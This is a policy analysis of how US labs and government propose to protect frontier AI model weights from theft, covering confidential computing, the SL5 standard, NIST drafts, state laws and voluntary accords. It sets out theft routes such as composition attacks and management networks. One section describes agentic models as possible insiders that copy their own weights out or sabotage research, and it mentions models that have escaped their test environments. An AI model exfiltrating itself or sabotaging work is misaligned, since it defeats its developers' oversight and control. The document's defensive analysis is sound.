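IAPS told the White House that state hacking might soon exceed what even the richest companies can counter alone, and that only governments have the powers and intelligence to protect such assets. An American company that broke into a hacker's server to delete stolen files would be committing a crime, while the military's Cyber Command can do it lawfully. Only the government can arrest people or impose sanctions, but prosecution can be slow. In the Ding case, more than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence, and the charge that concerned China failed.

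IAPS also suggested that the government help monitor AI labs' networks through a pilot modeled on CRISP, a program the Energy Department runs for electric utilities. A device at the edge of a participating utility's network sends data about its traffic to a national laboratory, where analysts compare the data with classified intelligence and tell the utility if something matches. This avoids one of the main difficulties with warnings, because the government can warn a utility without sharing the intelligence itself. The same approach would suit an AI lab's internal research network well. On the servers that answer customers, though, it would give a government laboratory data about the traffic of millions of chatbot users.

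Opponents of a larger government role can point out that the labs are rich and that much of the security work is routine. Google, for example, did not need the CIA's help to notice an employee uploading hundreds of files. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it sometimes keeps a software flaw secret to use for spying, and a lab may be running that software. Officials weigh this conflict case by case, without companies taking part.

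Government advice can also harm legitimate customers. In their September advisory, the agencies urged developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data. Labs cannot always tell a distiller from a heavy user, and the resellers deliberately mix the two. A startup with an honest reason to send thousands of similar questions could therefore get worse answers without being told. Anthropic has said that it wants countermeasures that do not degrade the service for legitimate customers, a stricter standard than the agencies set.

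## Security standards for AI data centers and the incentives to meet them

Warnings and cleared staff help a lab only if its computers can hold out against an intruder. The last four of Anthropic's eight recommendations on lab security deal with those computers. Anthropic asked the administration to:

1. direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to write "next-generation cyber and physical security standards" for AI clusters, the groups of linked machines that train models or run them for users (running a model is called inference);
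2. direct NIST to write technical standards for confidential computing, which keeps model weights and user data encrypted even while a chip is working on them;
3. use federal purchasing rules to encourage companies to adopt stronger security;
4. direct the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security "highly agentic models", which carry out long tasks on their own, may need.

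### Why a cluster needs its own standard

NIST publishes a catalogue of security measures, Special Publication 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt. The measures include encrypting data in transit and locking an account after repeated failed logins. They suit a bank or a government office, but NIST did not write them for a building where tens of thousands of accelerators (specialized AI chips) constantly read the same very valuable file at full speed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls the data centers that train frontier models a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place.

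Timing strengthens Anthropic's case. Anthropic expected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power, and it wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts for AI by then. Companies can patch software quickly, but they can't easily add shielding to a finished building or new security features to chips they have already bought. A standard that arrives after the construction boom will come too late for most of the new data centers.

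### Confidential computing, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on its way between computers. To calculate with the file, a computer has to decrypt it into memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read it. Confidential computing moves the decryption inside protected hardware. Suppose a lab wants to run its model in a data center that belongs to someone else:

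1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of the software it is about to run.
3. It signs the fingerprint with its secret key. Engineers call the signed result an attestation.
4. The lab's key server, which the lab keeps somewhere else, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
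5. If everything matches, the server sends the key that unlocks the weights, in a form only that accelerator can open.
6. The accelerator decrypts the weights in its own protected memory, and encrypts whatever it sends to other chips.

The data center's owner can see that the machine is busy and how much electricity it draws, but cannot see the weights.

| Attempted theft | Does confidential computing stop it? |
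|---|---|
| A burglar takes the disks | Yes. The disks hold only the encrypted file |
| The data center's administrator reads the server's memory | Yes. The readable copy is in the accelerator's protected memory |
| A hacker replaces the program that runs the model | Yes, if the fingerprint covers that program |
| A spy taps the cable between two accelerators | Only if the accelerators encrypt that connection |
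| An insider gets a leaky program onto the approved list | No. The key server will unlock the weights for it |
| A specialist opens the chip in a laboratory | Usually not |
| A customer distills the model | No. The customer needs only the answers |
| A hacker copies the weights from a less protected research server | No |

The chips on sale do not fully implement the scheme. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the weights. Manufacturers also don't promise to stop physical attacks, which a state might well try if it can get an agent into a data center.

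A subtler weakness is the composition attack, in which an intruder combines approved operations to steal the weights. One approved program might copy part of the weights into a temporary file, and another might send temporary files to an outside server for diagnosis. Neither looks wrong by itself. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's accelerators, removes the main processor from the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator check the sequence of tasks as well as each task. A lab could instead allow only a small set of fixed programs that it has verified in combination. This would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the lab's engineering harder.

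A NIST standard could define which of these attacks a product must withstand before its maker can call it confidential, and how an independent laboratory should test it. NIST already does this for encryption devices, with four levels of protection. Without such a standard, buyers have to rely on each manufacturer's description of its own product.

Google asked instead for joint research by government and industry on data center security, chip security and confidential computing. It suggested pilot projects that build on the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws. Google designs its own accelerators, so it can add a security feature once it solves the engineering problem. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so it has more use for a standard it can hold suppliers to. The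 White House adopted neither proposal in the AI Action Plan.

### Strict conditions abroad, faster approval at home

OpenAI made its most detailed proposals on data center security for data centers outside the United States. Lehane suggested them as conditions for close allies that wanted large numbers of American chips under a revised diffusion rule. They could include:

- no ties to the military or intelligence services of China and other embargoed countries;
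- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's accelerators, and no models that violate users' privacy or create risks such as theft;
- corporate control by companies with headquarters in allied countries;
- controls on cybersecurity, model weights and staff, which operators would keep updating and allied governments would ideally coordinate.

Countries with a record of letting chips leak to China would also need extra corporate controls and technology to detect diversion.

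The ban on Chinese equipment is the easiest condition to check, but it would block only one route of attack. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes Chinese-made components as especially risky and warns that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. The condition on weights, staff and cybersecurity matters most for preventing theft, but Lehane did not specify what it would require.

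OpenAI did not ask Washington to impose any of this on American labs at home, including at the large site then being built for it in Abilene, Texas. The closest it came was proposing a "Compact for AI" among allies, whose members would agree on "some common standards" for safeguarding data centers. It wanted less paperwork in its dealings with federal agencies.

A cloud service normally needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before agencies may use it. An independent assessor checks the service against up to several hundred measures from NIST's catalogue, and the provider then reports regularly on its security. Lehane wrote that approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for commercial equivalents, and that there was "no clear evidence" of better protection for government data. OpenAI proposed a faster path based on criteria such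 as:

- approval of the company's foreign ownership;
- a facility clearance;
- incorporation in the United States;
- a model of its own that ranks in the top 20 on a recognized test, for example MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects;
- a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm audits a company's security practices;
- a recent outside test by friendly hackers, with every problem they found dealt with.

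Only the last two directly concern the security of the service. OpenAI also wanted to let agencies test new tools on real data under a temporary waiver, while the supplier met FedRAMP's monitoring rules. It estimated that this would give agencies new AI services about a year earlier.

FedRAMP protects the government's data and the foreign conditions protect American companies' models, so there is no formal contradiction. But Anthropic wanted to use government purchasing to encourage better security, and easier approval would weaken that incentive. Suppliers have a reason to pay for protection if agencies may buy only from well-protected ones. Google's position was further from Anthropic's. It wanted agencies to reuse one another's approvals, automate their monitoring, and avoid special purchasing requirements "just because a system includes AI components". Those requirements would include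 a rule that rewards developers for guarding their model weights.

In its section on federal adoption, Anthropic also proposed a working group of the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to speed up AI purchases while keeping security standards rigorous. It did not explain how large the incentive to meet those standards should be. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were capped at $200 million each, while a large training data center costs billions. Purchasing rules may lead a lab to finish work it had already planned, but contracts of that size are unlikely to pay for a new kind of building.

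OpenAI and Google got much of what they wanted on FedRAMP. On 24 March 2025, eleven days after they filed, the General Services Administration, which runs the program, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x that relies more on automated checks. In August, the agency began giving priority to AI chat services for federal workers.

### A plan for the highest security level

The three companies had set no target for their own security. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a California think tank, proposed one in its comment on the AI Action Plan. It wanted American labs to be able to reach SL5, the RAND security level meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, within one to three months of deciding to.

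The institute proposed that the government support preparations for severe security and let the labs decide whether to adopt it. Severe security slows research, so a lab will put it off as long as it can. But some of the work takes years, so a lab that waits until the threat seems urgent will be too late. The institute thought that AI might begin to automate AI research as early as late 2025, and that small acts of sabotage then could compound into a large setback. It also asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that competing labs could solve the same security problems together.

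By this measure, Anthropic's requests were a good start, but they didn't set a target level of security. NIST standards and better chips are necessary for SL5, but a lab could meet a modest NIST standard and remain far below SL5. OpenAI's and Google's requests would have done less to bring American labs closer to SL5.

The institute had just set up an SL5 Task Force to do the preparation itself. In a talk in May 2025, its co-leader Lisa Thiergart described it as a group of about 40 people from across the industry, aiming to have the option within three years (*Security*). The technical side alone had 100 people by March 2026, when the task force published a first draft of a standard. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, former security chiefs at Google, and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. The draft notes that contributors do not necessarily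 endorse all of it.

Thiergart and colleagues designed it to withstand an operation by about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A lab would put its research on a network with no connection to the internet, spread across buildings that meet the government's rules for rooms where people read classified intelligence. The weights of the most sensitive models would stay in "weight enclaves" on that network. Only approved and signed code could run in the enclaves, and a physical limit on outgoing data would prevent a thief from removing the weights even if every other defense failed.

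The limit works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. If the weights fill two terabytes and the enclave can send out ten kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than six years. The same connection could carry about 2,500 tokens of text a second, enough for a few dozen people to read the model's answers as they appear, but far too little for a public chatbot. A lab with thousands of AI agents doing research would need a higher limit, which would let a thief copy the weights proportionally faster.

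The design therefore suits a model that a lab uses internally. To sell access to the model, the lab would have to put a copy on servers that customers can reach. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect automated research inside the labs to become the most valuable use of frontier models.

The hardest requirements to meet are that each enclave fit in one building complex and that transfers above the limit travel on encrypted disks. But developers are linking data centers in different places to train one model across them, partly because no single site has enough power. Under the draft, a courier might have to carry each day's updates between sites. The task force is asking for evidence on whether two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, could make long-distance links safe. If so, the restriction might be dropped.

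The draft relies on the labs in two other ways. It has a lab's own security chief approve secure rooms, whereas a government official must approve the rooms the government sets up for intelligence secrets. It also replaces government clearances with a private vetting scheme in five grades. Its writers call this the strongest version a company can manage alone, but they are unsure whether it is enough without the government.

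The target has also become less ambitious. The institute's 2025 comment gave one to three months for switching on SL5, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six, and the March 2026 draft says within six, with the option available by 2028 or 2029. The same web page says labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI automates AI research unless something changes. IFP, a Washington think tank, has called for a larger federal role, including an NSA-led effort to audit the software labs depend on, because a leading lab may have up to billions of lines of code.

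Congress has considered the antitrust request. Latta's 2026 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would let companies share information and help each other with AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. Latta is also a sponsor of the bill on sharing information about distillation.

### Which data centers the plan meant

The White House adopted the idea of new standards under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". According to AGORA's copy, AI will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data, so the data centers must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is almost a definition of SL5. The Defense Department, the Intelligence Community, the National Security Council and NIST are to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", working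 with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers.

It is unclear whether the action covers private training clusters. The heading and the reasoning point to buildings where agencies use finished models, but the action itself has no such limit, and the industry's involvement suggests that the standards could be applied elsewhere. Even a perfectly secure military data center, however, protects only its own copy of a model. The developer keeps another on its own cluster, and a thief will go after whichever copy is less protected.

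The plan also touches on OpenAI's conditions. The White House says in the section on building permits that the American AI industry should run on American products, with power and telecommunications free of technology from foreign adversaries. The plan's export packages must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", which could include OpenAI's conditions, but the plan does not adopt them. By August 2026, agencies were banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

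### NIST's first draft

NIST and CAISI responded to the plan a year later with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), which NIST published on 27 July. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST had already drafted security measures. Guo and Tomlinson interpret the plan's action as covering data centers that train models as well as those that run them, so their analysis applies to private clusters.

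They divide a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and list more than a dozen kinds of threat. One involves the small controller on each server's motherboard that lets technicians restart or repair the machine remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system, so ordinary security software does not monitor it, and an intruder who takes it over may be able to reach the whole server. IAPS lists management networks, which connect these controllers, among the routes thieves could use to remove weights.

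The advice is sound but general. Guo and Tomlinson recommend checking every user and device continuously, logging customers' queries to catch distillation, requiring human approval before a model goes into use, and adopting confidential computing. They explain confidential computing in a paragraph but set no requirements for it. They mention limiting outgoing data, the core of the SL5 draft, in one sentence, as an option for some high-security sites. They don't define security levels or specify which attackers a data center should withstand, so an operator could not tell whether it complied.

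The NIST draft is intended as groundwork for later guidelines and states that no established standards for AI data center security yet exist. It is narrower than Anthropic's request because it leaves out the building and its perimeter, power and cooling, suppliers, and staff, which NIST has assigned to a related project. NIST took comments until 25 September, and its publication record lists a draft but no final version.

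The White House plan was aimed at military and intelligence data centers, but the NIST draft does not automatically apply to them. NIST's guidelines cover national security systems, the computers that handle classified and military work, only if the officials in charge of those systems agree. Private companies may follow the draft voluntarily. Any standard for the military and intelligence data centers would have to come through the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which need not publish it.

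Voluntary NIST documents can become mandatory. Wiley notes that the general catalogue, SP 800-53, became mandatory for many contractors through purchasing rules and FedRAMP, and expects that agencies may also require the finished data center guidance. That would meet Anthropic's first and third requests together, some years after it made them.

### What Congress required of Pentagon suppliers

Congress came closest to Anthropic's idea of using government purchases. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defense act that also called for the NSA's security guidance, it ordered the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write it into its contracting rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* called this "an important first". (CMMC is the Pentagon's existing system for certifying its contractors' cybersecurity.)

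The law covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system. It addresses theft, tampering, insider threats and supply chain compromise, and applies to both physical and computer security. The strictest rules, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. A developer that signs such a contract could have to protect its own copy of the weights to nearly the standard of a classified network, a stricter standard than NIST's draft recommends for anyone.

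The rules would apply to a private training cluster only through a contract. They don't cover a lab's unreleased model, which a foreign intelligence service would want most, until the Pentagon acquires it. They also don't cover labs that sell nothing to the Pentagon. Anthropic has fallen out with the Pentagon, so it might not be subject to the kind of rule it requested.

Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of better security against the harm of slowing AI development, and set no deadline for the framework. It required only a progress report to the defense committees within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, and the Pentagon does not have to publish it. Section 1512, on the security of the Pentagon's own AI systems, called for a report by 31 August (U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*).

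The same act also has a provision closer to what OpenAI wanted. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for the Pentagon officials who approve cloud services. Congress thus asked for both stricter security and quicker approval. Officials can deliver both if they know exactly what to check, which is another reason to want a precise standard.

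### Models that could be the intruder

Anthropic's fourth request concerned future systems that, according to its filing, would work on a task for days or weeks and be able to operate a computer or laboratory equipment. Such a model could become an insider threat by copying its own weights to an outside server or damaging the research it was meant to do. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Director of National Intelligence, whose office writes the rules for rooms where classified information is handled, have long experience of guarding against insider threats.

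The White House did not order the study Anthropic wanted. The AI Action Plan recommended a DARPA program on understanding and controlling AI systems, and a hackathon to test such systems for weaknesses, coordinated by several agencies including the Energy Department. Both concern how models behave more than the security protecting them. No such study had become public by early December 2026.

Other groups have begun to address the security risks from AI agents themselves. Guo and Tomlinson call agents "insiders" because they act autonomously, but offer no separate defenses against them. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that many SL5 measures would work against both spies and AI agents. A limit on outgoing data, for example, slows a model trying to copy itself as much as it slows a hacker. Under the task force's draft, a model's experiments would run outside the weight enclaves,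 and code would have to be tested and signed before running inside them, so a model could not simply rewrite the software that guards its weights. Thiergart and colleagues left for a later version the measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

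## What the companies wanted and offered in return

Officials wanted to know what the newest AI models could do, and only the companies that built them could show this before release. In their 2025 filings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered the government some access or information in return, on different terms.

| | OpenAI (Lehane) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to the government | Information about risks and capabilities, with access "where appropriate" | Models for testing, and more information about how labs build, test and protect them | Voluntary evaluations and model documentation |
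| State laws | Override those on frontier model security for companies that take part | No request | Override those that affect frontier models |
| Compulsory testing | No | Yes, if evidence of critical national security risk appears | No |
| Security practices | Strong protection for whatever companies share | Government should encourage labs to share them | No mandatory disclosure that could guide attackers |
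| Liability | Protection for companies that take part | No request | None for misuse by customers |

Anthropic did not make its offer depend on getting anything back. OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's front door

Lehane suggested that the Commerce Department run a voluntary program with the White House's AI czar, perhaps by converting the AI Safety Institute, which had tested models under President Biden. Companies that joined would deal with this office, the "front door", instead of approaching each agency separately. They would keep officials informed about risks and useful capabilities, and agencies would set up sites to test models on their own secure premises. In return, the companies would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, confidentiality for what they shared, and protection from liability. That protection would include relief from state rules on "frontier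 model security". Lehane's only example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had already vetoed.

Lehane presented this as relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The figure covers AI bills of every kind, and most bills never become law, so it is a poor measure of the burden on a frontier lab.

Congress has made a similar trade before. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what victims of a terrorist attack can recover from a company if the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed and approved its anti-terrorism product, such as an airport scanner. Under Lehane's outline, a company would only have to join to get protection.

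### The security duty in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, taking account of "advanced persistent threats" (patient, well-funded attackers who usually work for governments). Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down, a published safety and security protocol with sensitive parts removed, and a yearly outside audit. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

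OpenAI was therefore asking, in the same list, for federal help against foreign spies and for relief from a bill that would have made labs defend themselves against those spies. The combination is awkward because the best argument for public help is that labs have too little reason to spend on preventing theft, and the most direct remedy for that is to legally require them to spend more.

OpenAI could answer that it objected to fifty different sets of rules, not to security. There are good reasons to have one national rule instead of many. Defending the country against foreign intelligence services is a federal job, California's attorney general has no intelligence on foreign hackers, and Lehane's program would have coordinated technical standards for safeguarding models. But these reasons don't justify having no binding rule, and the program would have been "purely voluntary".

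This objection doesn't defeat the request for warnings, since a lab can't learn from a regulation that a foreign intelligence service has its contractor's password. It is a stronger objection to the request for liability protection. If the public is to help labs because they underspend on security, it can reasonably insist that they first spend enough. Congress could do that by overriding state security rules only for companies that meet a federal standard at least as strict.

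OpenAI's proposal was better than Google's at giving companies a reason to take part. Lehane offered relief from state laws only to companies that did, so those laws would still have applied to the rest. Google wanted Washington to override state laws on frontier models for everyone, so a company could have declined the voluntary evaluations and still had the relief.

Google also argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step, so developers should not answer for what their customers do. But the same principle would make a lab, or the cloud company that runs its servers, responsible for the theft of its weights, because nobody has more control over the servers that hold them.

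### Would publishing security practices help thieves?

Anthropic urged the administration to encourage AI companies to share more about how they develop and test their models, and about "the security practices they use to prevent them being stolen". It wanted the companies to reach a common standard of disclosure, mainly so that the government would have the information it needed. Google told the White House to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or give adversaries "a roadmap" for getting around protections. It preferred model cards, the summaries of a model's abilities and limits that developers already publish.

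A confidential report to a federal agency would satisfy both companies, since Anthropic mostly had the government in mind as the reader and Google was worried about competitors and attackers.

It is harder to say whether the public should see the practices too. Google cited no case in which a disclosure had helped an attacker, and security engineers have long argued against relying on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and engineers now apply the idea to security in general.

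In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, and published a summary of them. One measure, like the SL5 draft's, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, and knowing about the limit does not help a thief get around it. Anthropic also disclosed that the protections were aimed mainly at attackers who do not work for governments. That is of some interest to foreign intelligence services, though it probably did not surprise them.

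A lab can safely publish that two employees must approve any copy of the weights, but not which two, which remote access software they use, or which problems from the last audit remain unfixed. Comparable disclosures would also show thieves which lab is the weakest. But foreign intelligence services can probe the labs' defenses themselves, while customers and legislators cannot, so secrecy probably hides more from the public than from spies. As a compromise, an outside auditor could confirm that a lab had reached, say, level 3 of RAND's security levels without anyone publishing how.

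### What the plan adopted

The White House gave OpenAI and Google much less than they wanted on state laws. The AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funding for AI, and told the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI rules interfered with its work. It also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. The White House had little room to go further, because three weeks earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the president's budget bill.

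The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. All three companies had requested something close to this, and the plan did not require developers to submit models. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it described the center as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, a role similar to the "front door" OpenAI wanted. CAISI could not offer protection from lawsuits or state laws.

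The plan did not require developers to disclose anything about their safety tests or their security.

Anthropic published its response the same day. It welcomed the plan, noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own filing, and praised the support for CAISI and for research into how AI models work and how to control them. Apart from the chip sales to China, its complaint was about transparency. Anthropic wanted basic requirements for developers to report publicly on their safety testing and what their models can do, and "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic". It pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had voluntary safety frameworks. A requirement would therefore have been a small burden for those three, and would have mattered mostly for companies without a framework.

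Anthropic wanted a single national standard. Until there was one, it opposed any attempt to stop states from acting, and it called the ten-year moratorium "too blunt an instrument". On lab security, its response mentioned "security coordination" only in passing and did not return to the idea that labs should share their security practices.

### California's second law

OpenAI sought a similar bargain with California. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it proposed that the state treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. CAISI's agreements, however, are about testing models, so a lab could let CAISI test every model it builds and still secure the weights poorly.

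On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

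SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection, whereas SB 53 requires a company to describe the protection it has chosen, so a lab with modest defenses can comply by describing them honestly. The description is still binding, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. That is a small sum to these companies, but a public finding that a lab had neglected its own security rules could drive away customers.

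The law also deals with Google's roadmap objection. Companies may remove details that would endanger their cybersecurity, their trade secrets, public safety or national security, as long as they explain what kind of material they removed and why. They must keep the complete version for five years.

The law is weakest on what happens after a theft. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage, the company would not have to report it. Nor would it have to report a break-in like the one at OpenAI in 2023, in which the hacker did not reach the models.

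### Washington against the state laws

Trump returned to the state laws in December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state requirements. A disclosure law such as SB 53 is an obvious candidate to be overridden. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and it is doubtful that the FCC, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, has the power to regulate AI developers.

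The White House then asked Congress to preempt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June, Rep. Obernolte's office released a discussion draft of a federal AI law, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

Google changed its position while these proposals were pending. In June 2026 it wrote that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, though it still wanted the federal government to take the lead. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an independent regulator for frontier AI, which the industry would pay for and a federal agency would oversee. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member and have to follow its rules.

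Under Google's proposal, each developer would publish a framework outlining its "cybersecurity practices designed to secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer", which is nearly the wording of SB 53. Fifteen months earlier Google had warned against overbroad disclosure, but it could argue that an outline gives attackers no roadmap. Outside auditors would check each year whether a lab had followed its framework and report confidentially to the regulator, so the sensitive part would stay private.

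Google's proposed regulator is modeled partly on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which already writes mandatory cybersecurity rules for the power grid under federal supervision. That is an encouraging precedent for lab security. Google's audits would be gentler, at least at first. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and a company could fix problems before the report became final. An auditor who reads only documents can check whether a lab forbids copying weights to a laptop, but not whether someone has done it.

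### Testing by agreement

Anthropic had proposed that the government first build the ability to evaluate models, then use it to gather evidence, and make testing compulsory if the evidence showed critical national security risks. It did not define "critical" or say who would decide. What its Mythos model later found in classified government systems looks like the kind of evidence Anthropic had in mind, but testing remained voluntary.

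Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

The executive order of 2 June then set up a second voluntary arrangement, in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models and the NSA has a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). At a White House meeting on 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the resulting framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models the framework covers or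 which "trusted partners" get early access to them. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, urged the president to release it.

The secrecy makes it hard to judge how the framework affects lab security. Early access can make theft easier, because each tester or partner who receives a model, or a login to it, is another target. The risk is lowest when testers use the model on the developer's own servers and highest when they receive the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted testing on secure government computers, which would protect a copy better than most private offices could.

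None of these arrangements binds a company that declines to join, but the government can still put pressure on it by withholding contracts or using its powers over exports, as Anthropic found in June 2026. That pressure depends on who is in favor at the White House. There is no published rule on what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate, and the public cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

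### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks in the two-page document:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers risks from hacking, biological and chemical threats, and the company makes sure its models do not break into computer systems.
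2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole system and receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

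None of the four layers is about theft. The first comes closest, but it concerns models that get into other people's systems rather than espionage against the labs. The emphasis reflects incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed in the preceding months, in which their models went beyond their test environments.

Earlier promises had gone further on this point. In July 2023 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI promised President Biden they would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and Nvidia joined them that September. So five of the six companies that signed Trump's accord had already voluntarily promised to guard their weights.

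The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objected that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers run models for OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign, so the accord does not cover every company that holds copies of the signatories' weights.

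Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since set deadlines for the accord. The six companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gave the deadline for minimum internal control standards as 31 January 2027.

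On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors generally treat a company with a working compliance program more leniently, so companies have a practical reason to take the audits seriously. However, the guidance is about misconduct by companies, whereas a lab that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service is the victim of a crime.

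Anthropic signed the accord and still wants legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay with a five-part proposal for what an AI law should contain.

In early December it was still undecided whether the minimum standards would cover theft. They could do so with little extra work, because an auditor who checks whether a model can get out of its test environment already needs to see how data leaves the lab's network, which is also the first thing to examine when asking whether a thief could steal the weights. Clayton is well placed to ask for this because he coordinates the intelligence agencies that track the thieves.
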